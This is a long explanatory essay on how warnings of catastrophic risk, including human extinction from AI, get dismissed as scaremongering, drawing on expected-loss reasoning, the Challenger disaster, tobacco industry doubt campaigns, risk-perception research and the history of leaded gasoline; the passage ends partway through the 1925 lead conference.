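# Public dismissal of catastrophic risks as scaremongering, and the part played by vested interests

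## What it means to call a warning scaremongering

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill or ruin people on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Examples include nuclear war and a pandemic much deadlier than any on record. People who warn of such events are often accused of scaremongering, which means spreading alarm that the evidence does not justify. The word usually also implies that the speaker knows the alarm is unjustified or gains from it.

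People who call a warning scaremongering may have something to gain themselves. A cigarette company loses customers if smokers come to believe that smoking will kill them, and a researcher who studies a danger may lose funding if everyone decides it is imaginary. Both have a vested interest, meaning a stake in money, power, career or reputation that depends on which belief prevails.

### Three claims in one word

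Someone who calls a warning scaremongering claims that the danger is small, that the person giving the warning should know this, and that they gain from the alarm. People tend to offer evidence for one of these claims and assume the other two.

The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* is a fairly typical case. It argues against the idea of artificial intelligence (AI) as a mind that hardware does not constrain, then adds that many of those calling for regulation work for established AI companies or have ties to them, so "fearmongering presents an opportunity". This may well be correct, but it is evidence about the speakers, and it would be just as true if the danger were real. Smoke detector companies, for example, profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger. Someone with nothing to gain from a warning can also be sincere and badly wrong.

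Even the claim that a danger is small can mean either that its probability is negligible or that people should ignore it although its probability is not negligible. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians in London held a press conference for its report on smoking. According to Charles Fletcher, who was involved in the launch and whose account appears in *Medicine and the Public*, a reporter remarked that a heavy smoker of 55 had only a one in 23 risk of lung cancer. The College's president asked whether he would fly with an airline if one in 23 of its planes crashed, and the reporter agreed that he would not. They had briefly disagreed about how seriously to take the risk, though not about its size. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* a philosopher complains that when colleagues dismiss the dangers of AI, it is usually unclear which of the two claims they are making. One reader who disagreed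 with that argument objected first to the probability and then, separately, to the conclusion.

### Four outcomes and a rule

A danger is real or it is not, and people heed the warning or dismiss it. That gives four outcomes.

| | People heed the warning | People dismiss the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Precautions prevent or reduce the harm | Missed alarm: the harm arrives and nobody has prepared |
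| The danger is not real | False alarm: the precautions cost money and buy nothing | False alarm: little lost |

Nobody knows which row they are in when they have to choose. At best they have a probability, and the simplest rule for using it is that a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm times the size of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution. In symbols, *p* × *L* > *C*. (This assumes that the precaution removes the danger entirely. If it only lowers the probability, then the amount by which it lowers it takes the place of *p*.)

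Suppose, using invented figures, that losing a rocket and its crew counts as a loss of $5 billion, and that a $10 million repair would prevent it. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 million, and the repair is well worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $50,000, and the repair looks like a waste. The repair breaks even when the chance of failure is *C* divided by *L*, here 1 in 500.

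The repair is plainly right if the chance of failure is 1 in 100, even though the rocket would have flown safely without it 99 times out of 100. So a warning can deserve attention even when the harm would probably never have come, and a critic who points afterwards to the safe flight has not shown that the warning was foolish. The record of past false alarms is still relevant to how far to trust the next person who estimates *p*.

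In real disputes, some of the numbers are usually missing. A US government-sponsored evaluation of risky experiments on H5N1 influenza put a figure on the risks but could describe the benefits only in words, according to Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017). *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* suggests turning the risk into a price, through an official assessment or compulsory liability insurance, and adding it to the cost of the research. This would also address the question of who pays, which the rule leaves out. A company often pays for a precaution while everybody else bears the loss it is meant to prevent, so the company can gain by delaying a precaution that the rule would recommend.

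### Big bang, low bar

The break-even point falls as the loss grows. If the loss from the rocket were a thousand times larger, $5 trillion, the threshold would drop to 1 in 500,000, and the repair would be worth paying for even at odds of 1 in 100,000. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues more generally in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks educated people overlook this partly because it has no catchphrase like "correlation is not causation", and he has tried to supply one.

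Institutions that deal with familiar risks already work this way. Price takes an example from a fellow philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to have one, because missing a real one is so dangerous, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. There is no such settled practice for new risks. Price advises listening to the experts, expecting them to say unwelcome things, and remembering that others with interests at stake have their own reasons for disrespecting whoever gives the warning.

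His main example of getting this wrong is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to be below freezing, he and his colleagues argued for hours for a delay, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed. Then George Hardy of NASA, the US space agency, said he was appalled by the recommendation, and his colleague Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Neither remark was about the O-rings, but Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

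The physicist Richard Feynman examined the numbers for the presidential commission on the accident. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that management's figure would mean launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one. The record didn't support that, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed that 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature designs, and that special care might push the figure below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Officials also took comfort from earlier flights on which hot gas had eroded the seals only a third of the way to the point of failure, and called this a safety factor of three. But the seals weren't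 designed to erode at all, and Feynman took the erosion as a sign that something was wrong.

Engineers also disagreed with one another about the shuttle, so this was not simply a dispute between honest engineers and dishonest managers. For the main engines, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman did not accuse the managers of lying. He wrote that they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", left open for whose benefit, and thought that officials had fooled themselves. He showed that the reassurance was wrong without having to settle why it was given. A fair accusation of scaremongering needs to keep the same two questions apart, whether the warning is wrong and why it was given.

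Price chose *Challenger* knowing how it ended, so the case doesn't show how often warnings come true. He argues that the bar should drop much further when eight billion lives are at stake, rather than the seven lost on *Challenger*. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk from AI.

### The *Nature* editorial

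"Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival, "are not constructive". It also suggested that talk of AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

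Price argues that the editors could not have known enough about AI to be so dismissive, though he does not try to show that they were wrong. Leading AI scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, take the danger seriously, and the editors had assembled no comparable expertise on the other side. Since wrongly dismissing such a danger would do so much harm, the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who dismiss it, and Price calls such dismissal "little short of reckless". Some years earlier, *Nature*'s editors had taken a different line. When an American think tank mocked Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as "alarmists" about AI, the journal defended their "legitimate concerns", according to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*.

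A similar but better argument than the editors' is that attention is limited, and a remote danger may deserve less of it than harms already under way. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* takes roughly this position. It says it is good that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, but that they still need to understand the existential one. Price's principle is compatible with this view, though he would rather see one community work on both, partly because early decisions about a technology limit later ones. He has good reason to object, however, when a warning is called fearmongering because the risk is less urgent.

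Price's argument about motive is weaker. He treats the remark about technology firms as a slur on the scientists involved, but whether companies profit from talk of doom is a factual question, and they may. Price also has a stake, since he helped found a center that exists to draw attention to such risks, and he is open about that role.

### Does the principle prove too much?

If small probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, then anyone can demand a precaution by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. The rule *p* × *L* > *C* doesn't prevent this, because a large enough *L* will satisfy it however small *p* is, and anyone can claim a large *L*.

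Price grants that the worry is reasonable, but answers that people have to rely on experts to filter out the wild claims, and that in the case of AI the probabilities researchers give are far from tiny. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price (2024) replies more generally that he is much more confident that a risk like AI needs study than he is about what the study will find. This implies a lower bar for investigating a risk than for acting on it.

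The rocket example shows why. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then $500,000, so a $10 million repair is not worth it. Now suppose a $200,000 test would reveal for certain whether this rocket will fail. One time in 10,000, the test finds the fault and the owner spends $10 million to save $5 billion. Averaged over all tests, including those that find nothing, that saves about $499,000 per test, so the test is worth its price even though repairing the rocket without testing it is not.

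Price has applied the same reasoning to a possible benefit. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. Most laboratories failed to repeat the result, and "cold fusion" became a byword for bad science. Price argued that a new source of energy would be valuable enough to justify a second look. Google funded one, and its researchers reported mainly negative results in 2019. A skeptic might cite this as an example of what a low bar for investigation lets in, but the work took only some laboratory time and didn't require anyone to redesign a power grid.

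The reply has limits. Research money is limited too, so someone must still choose which unlikely dangers to study first. Some dangers can't be tested safely, so decisions about them have to rest on judgment about *p*, which was the original disagreement. And people who issue warnings often want a ban or a pause, which requires a stronger case than a research grant does.

### Doubt as a product

Disputes about risk are harder because some people who express doubt are not trying to find out the truth. The best-known evidence of this comes from the cigarette industry.

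The historian Allan Brandt testified in the US Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* that by late 1953 researchers had published at least five epidemiological studies of smoking and lung cancer, and magazines were telling smokers about them. On December 14 Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, brought the heads of the largest American cigarette companies together at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The Los Angeles Times (1994), working from the companies' confidential papers, dates their meeting with John Hill, of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, to December 15. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill convinced them they would do better to support science than to shun it, because research could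 sow doubt.

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the committee's job was to insist that nobody had proved that smoking causes disease while assuring the public that the best scientists were looking into it. The companies had a model in the research body that sugar producers had founded in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* documents that the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director in 1954.

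A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains the line "Doubt is our product". Its writer explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a means of establishing a controversy. The tobacco strategy is to delay regulation by promoting the view that the science of a product's harm is unsettled. The companies did not have to win the scientific argument to do this, as long as it seemed to be continuing.

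The risk researcher Seth Baum calls doubt of this sort politicized skepticism, meaning doubt that someone voices for a purpose other than understanding the question better. Intellectual skepticism does aim at better understanding, and Evarts Graham's doubts about the dangers of smoking are a good example. Graham, a leading surgeon in St. Louis and a heavy smoker, doubted that cigarettes caused lung cancer. He reasoned that if they did, the disease should appear more often in both lungs. He and a medical student, Ernst Wynder, gathered the smoking histories of 684 patients and compared them with a control group. In 1950 they reported that smoking looked like at least one important factor, although Graham, as a smoker, had an interest in the answer and had wanted a different one.

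The difference between Graham and the tobacco committee is obvious in hindsight, but it would have been much less so in 1950, when an honest statistician and a cigarette salesman could both have said that the evidence was incomplete. A single person can also have mixed motives, and may find it easy to believe what earns them money. A company can also find scientists who already have sincere doubts and give them money or a larger audience, without corrupting anyone. Whether someone's doubts shrink as evidence comes in is some guide to their motives, though honest scientists can be stubborn too.

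The cigarette companies' internal documents finally exposed their intentions. The first research based on these documents appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, more than forty years after the meeting at the Plaza. Before then, anyone judging the industry's doubts had to rely mostly on the evidence about smoking.

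## How people judge dangers that have never happened

Most people cannot check the evidence about a new danger themselves, so they judge it in other ways. Those who warn of catastrophes often argue that this puts them at a disadvantage, because people discount anything that has never happened, but most of the evidence usually offered for this claim concerns dangers that had happened before. If the claim is true, a company that wants to delay regulation needs to do little to make the public dismiss a warning.

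### What comes to mind

The claim rests largely on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. For scale, the researchers told some participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

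In one study, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Participants who were given the death toll from motor vehicle accidents estimated that botulism killed 379 people a year and heart disease 25,900, when the actual figures were about two and 738,000. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but participants thought homicide killed about four times as many as diabetes. News coverage may have contributed to these errors. When the researchers surveyed the local newspaper for reports of deaths, homicide came up 278 times and diabetes never did.

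If people need examples to think a danger likely, then a danger without any should seem unlikely to them. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because people had heard of everything on the list. The two groups put deaths from smallpox, the only cause listed that killed nobody, at 37 and 88 a year. So a danger may only need to come to mind, and a film or a frightening article can bring it to mind even if it has never happened.

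### Insurance after a flood

Insurance records show what people do about a rare danger, which may differ from what they tell psychologists. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared 643 flood disasters in the United States with purchases of flood insurance. Coverage in flooded communities rose by up to 9 percent after a flood, then declined until Gallagher could no longer detect any effect after nine years. The flood had not changed the price of insurance, and most communities already had decades of flood records, so one more flood added little information about the risk. Coverage also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that were not flooded but watched the same local television news. *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012) reports that people who took out new policies between 2001 and 2009 typically kept them for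 only two to four years.

People noticing a danger and then forgetting it is only one possible explanation for this pattern. Gallagher could not rule out that the people who remembered the flood had moved away. In *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, Petkov and Ortega (2024) point to a rule that homeowners who accept federal disaster aid must keep flood insurance for three years. After Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in 2012, insurance coverage in the official flood zone rose and then fell back after three years, as one would expect from the rule. Just outside the zone, where insurance was voluntary and cheap, coverage stayed high for a decade or more. Many of these homeowners had probably never seen their homes flood before, and they seem to have changed their minds permanently.

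Professionals also neglect rare dangers. According to Kunreuther (2009), in *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication*, most commercial insurance policies in the United States still covered terrorism free of charge even after the first attack on the World Trade Center in 1993. Both floods and terrorism had happened before, so these cases show that people prepare too little for rare events. Extending that finding to events with no precedent requires a further inference.

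### Yudkowsky's argument

Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could cause human extinction, drew on this finding in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He reasoned that because humanity has never gone extinct, people may well underestimate the chance that it will.

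He also argued that people respond weakly to the size of a disaster. In one experiment, researchers asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Perhaps everyone pictured a single bird soaked in oil and chose an amount based on that image. People are only slightly more sensitive to scale when the victims are human. When researchers raised the stated number of deaths from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove the risk rose only fourfold. The rule *p* × *L* > *C* would justify spending up to 600 times as much.

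But some of the biases Yudkowsky lists would make people too frightened. Business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $7.44 for terrorism insurance that covered the whole trip, but $17.19 for insurance that covered only the flight home. The narrower policy was worth less, but the danger it covered was probably easier to picture. A detailed story about how the world might end could seem more likely than it is for the same reason. Yudkowsky complains that journalists writing about AI keep mentioning the *Terminator* films.

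He also noted that nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about existential risks, so he was extrapolating from research on other subjects, such as birds and floods. He warned that anyone who knows enough biases can find one in any argument they dislike, and advised readers to show that their opponent has the facts wrong before blaming bias. That is good advice both for people who dismiss warnings and for people who explain the dismissals by psychology.

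### New dangers that alarmed people

Other research points almost the opposite way. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) discusses both why people do or don't protect themselves against rare hazards and what makes the risks of a technology acceptable to them. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues had been studying the second question since the 1970s by asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and dreadful they seemed. People tended to worry more about hazards that they dreaded or that were unfamiliar. Nuclear power, which scored high on both, worried people far more than its record of deaths would suggest.

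In the 1970s, scientists working with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, warned that it might cause a disaster, although none had occurred. At first people praised them for their restraint. Then the debate grew heated, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and critics ended up vilifying the scientists who had urged caution. People paid attention to this danger even though it was hypothetical.

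Vividness may explain much of this. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others. When the researchers described the cancer unemotionally, students would pay more to remove the larger risk. When they described the death in gruesome detail, students would pay about the same to remove either.

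The same book chapter describes "virgin risks", which people have neither experienced nor thought much about. Berger and colleagues argue that people tend to notice the tiny probability of such risks without considering how large the loss would be. Their example is an asteroid of the kind that may have killed the dinosaurs, for which they cite odds of 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million a year. They expect too little spending before the first disaster of a given kind and too much just after it. On this view, people may either ignore or panic about a danger that nobody has lived through, depending on whether anyone has made it easy to picture.

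### Experts who worry more than the public

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) tries to explain why the public seems to overreact to some risks and neglect others. Societies can learn from experience how to solve a "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Wiener argues that societies get no chance to learn from rare catastrophes. Dangers that people have experienced and remember vividly tend to worry the public more than they worry experts, but he suggests that rare catastrophic dangers tend to worry experts more.

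Wiener gives three main reasons for this neglect. People have no example to recall, which he calls the unavailability heuristic. They also grow numb as the number of victims rises, as the bird experiment suggests. The third reason is an institutional problem he calls underdeterrence, in which the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain someone whose project might destroy the world, because nobody would be left to sue. He concludes that the best case for precautions rests more on people's inability to learn from experience than on scientific uncertainty. But he warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

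Wiener's account fits asteroids well but recombinant DNA badly, since the public became alarmed about an accident that nobody had experienced. Another, simpler reason for the gap between experts and the public may be that people who already worry about a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it. Experts' greater concern is still some evidence that the danger is real, but weaker evidence than if they had come to the subject by chance.

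### How bad extinction would be

Experiments on extinction itself began to appear about a decade after Yudkowsky asked for them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, started by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said that it would. The researchers then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to find out how bad people think it is. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

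- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most people surveyed by Schubert and colleagues ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80 percent of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as the worst. The researchers then asked these people which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everyone dying. Someone who counts deaths will choose the first difference, but someone who thinks mainly about the people who might have lived later will choose the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80 percent of its population but not from extinction. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

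They also gave some people one of four other versions of the question. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, they reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, they told people that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad.

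| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. The zebra and sterility versions support this, though in the US sample the effect of the sterility version was small enough to be due to chance. But even though the reminder strongly suggested an answer, half of the British participants who saw it still did not find extinction uniquely bad. Many of them may care more about people alive now than about people who might exist later, a moral view that plenty of philosophers share.

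The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the original question and gave the usual ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. People who warn of extinction may therefore agree with their audience about its probability but disagree about how great the loss would be.

### Sixth out of eight

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median American participant put the chance of human extinction within about a century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. The median in an earlier survey of 80 experts on extinction risks was 6 percent. These results fit poorly with the claim that people refuse to believe in unprecedented dangers, and with Wiener's claim, if his claim is that the public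 thinks such dangers less likely than experts do.

The figures may not mean much, though. Kunreuther describes a study in which people judged a chemical plant about equally safe whether its yearly chance of a catastrophic accident was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1 million. Someone who answers "5 percent" may only mean that extinction could happen. When an earlier survey asked people for a time frame, only 3.1 percent expected extinction within 100 years.

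Most participants thought something could be done about the risk of extinction, and 92 percent of one American sample said humanity could reduce it at least slightly. But when Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China.

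The researchers tried two ways of changing people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but people's priorities barely changed. In another experiment, participants took a 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Their priorities did not change either, and they put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among those who had not taken the lesson.

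Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data give some reason to doubt this. Both experiments used a scale from −3 (strongly favoring an everyday issue such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly favoring the prevention of extinction). Participants who received neither treatment averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. Those in the first had just read about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth, which may explain the difference. In another of the surveys, which asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. People's answers seem to depend a good deal on which other issues they are asked to weigh against extinction.

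### Reasons not to believe

Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who argues that people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a conclusion they like, but whether it forces them to believe one they dislike. In experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They worked harder at finding fault with the arguments they disagreed with, and came away with more extreme views. Students who knew more about politics were more prone to this, presumably because they could think of more objections.

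People sometimes play down a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported that Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of global warming when it came with a free-market remedy than when it came with government regulation. They called this solution aversion, and also found it among supporters of gun control, who played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. In 2010 Irina Feygina and colleagues found that people more inclined to defend the existing social and economic system were also more likely to deny environmental problems. The tendency weakened when the researchers presented environmental protection as a patriotic way of preserving that system.

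These people had doubts without a company paying them. But a company could use the same habits by talking about what a regulation would cost, without disputing the science. Praising the product might work too. In another experiment Yudkowsky describes, people who learned more about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power came to think it less risky, although they had learned nothing about the risks.

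Americans already take sides on global warming and burglary, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to a danger that has never happened and isn't associated with a political party. The bias can also make people more receptive to a warning. For example, someone who already wants the government to restrain technology companies has a reason to welcome the claim that AI is dangerous.

### An audience at Harvard

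Most participants in these studies had probably given extinction little thought. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at an hour-long event on the subject. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. On March 11, 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

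Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent before the event to 60–80 percent after it. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

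The audience was far from representative of the public, since people who go out on a Wednesday evening to hear the co-author of a book with that title are likely to be worried already. About half of them did not complete both surveys. Even before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question about probability in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. People who answered the Harvard version of that question were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

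Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The survey took place on a single evening, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Still, several newcomers took an unprecedented danger more seriously after an hour of argument, without any disaster to prompt them.

### Three kinds of dismissal

The surveys offer little evidence that the public dismisses the danger of extinction in the sense of not believing in it. People do, however, find reasons to doubt a danger when they dislike what they would have to do about it.

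They may instead mean that people believe in the danger but don't give it priority, as with most of the participants who ranked extinction sixth. This need not be a mistake. Someone can think extinction is fairly likely and still put healthcare first, because they care most about people who are suffering now or because they doubt that anyone knows how to make extinction less likely.

People can also believe in a danger, think it is urgent, and do nothing. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke came under the door of a room. When people were alone, 75 percent left to report it. When they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it, even as the room became hazy. They could all see the smoke, but people in experiments of this kind keep glancing at the others to check whether it is an emergency, and the others look calm.

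The cigarette companies tried to influence what people believed about the danger of smoking. A company facing a new warning could also say that other problems are more pressing, or make sure that the experts people see on television look relaxed. It could do either without saying anything false about the danger.

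## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 1996

Like the cigarette companies, any maker of a product that people suspect is dangerous can gain by keeping the question open, because it goes on earning money while the government waits.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why companies in this position tend to be better organized than the people they might harm. A regulation may cost a few firms a great deal, so each has good reason to pay for lobbyists and research. The harm may be much larger in total, but it is spread over millions of people who each lose a little. They would benefit from the regulation whether or not they campaigned for it, so most of them sensibly leave the campaigning to someone else.

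### What a year of delay is worth

Suppose, with invented figures again, that a product earns its maker $100 million a year and that the government plans to ban it next year. A campaign to persuade officials that they need more research would add 5 percentage points to the chance that they wait another year. That added chance is worth 5 percent of $100 million, or $5 million, so a firm that cared only about profit would pay up to that much for the campaign, even though it would make no difference 19 times out of 20.

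Suppose that each year of sales does $2 billion of harm. A firm that expected to pay for all of it would stop selling at once. But someone would first have to sue and prove that the product caused the harm, perhaps decades later, and the firm cannot pay more than it owns. If it is worth $500 million and has a 10 percent chance of ever losing such a case, its expected loss is $50 million, half of what it earns from the extra year. Its shareholders normally have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested, and once the damage is enough to bankrupt the firm, further damage costs them nothing. Wiener's underdeterrence is the extreme case, in which nobody is left to sue.

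The arithmetic shows only that a firm can profit from delay, because real managers also have consciences and reputations. Historians need companies' letters and contracts to find out what the companies did, and many such documents survive from the dispute over leaded gasoline.

### A cure for engine knock

In 1921 General Motors was far behind Ford in sales, and its Cadillac had an engine knock (Needleman, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*). Knock, the noise an engine makes when its fuel burns too fast, kept engineers from building more fuel-efficient engines. Charles Kettering's research laboratory at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. The new fuel went on sale on February 1, 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive, and left the word "lead" off the label.

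Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts how the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 of "a serious menace to the public health" from lead dust on busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year. He suggested relying on the industry for data. In December Thomas Midgley, who had led the search for the additive, told the Surgeon General that nobody had collected any experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

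General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. It asked the bureau not to issue progress reports, because newspapers were "apt to give scare headlines". By August 1924 Ethyl had a contract requiring the bureau to submit its papers to the company for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publishing them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their own letters, in case one leaked.

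### The deaths of 1924

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers in Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the product "looney gas". A supervisor suggested the men had gone insane from working too hard. Midgley had taken a long vacation in Florida in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning, but he blamed careless workers, and at a press conference he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead to show it was harmless.

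Reporters soon learned of deaths at two other plants, and New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel. The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger to the public from exhaust seemed remote.

The bureau could have been right. The dead men had worked with concentrated tetraethyl lead, while motorists and pedestrians would breathe small amounts of lead dust. The deaths showed that the additive was dangerous to make, but gave little evidence of whether living near a busy road would harm anyone.

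In a speech on April 21, 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). Two weeks later, Ethyl suspended sales.

### A gift of God

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought together the companies, their critics, labor leaders and health officials in Washington on May 20, 1925. He began by telling them that no federal law allowed him to stop interstate shipments of tetraethyl lead even if it proved harmful, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925).

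Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon of gasoline go perhaps 50 percent further. He said the country could not abandon it merely because of fears. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labor group, replied that it had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned.

Henderson estimated how much lead people would inhale. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, and he could calculate how much lead a car would emit per liter of carbon monoxide. He concluded that someone who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would take in about half a milligram of lead, and that garage workers would take in much more. One authority held that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson acknowledged that some of the lead would stick in mufflers,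 but he pointed out that nobody would accept a similar dose in drinking water.

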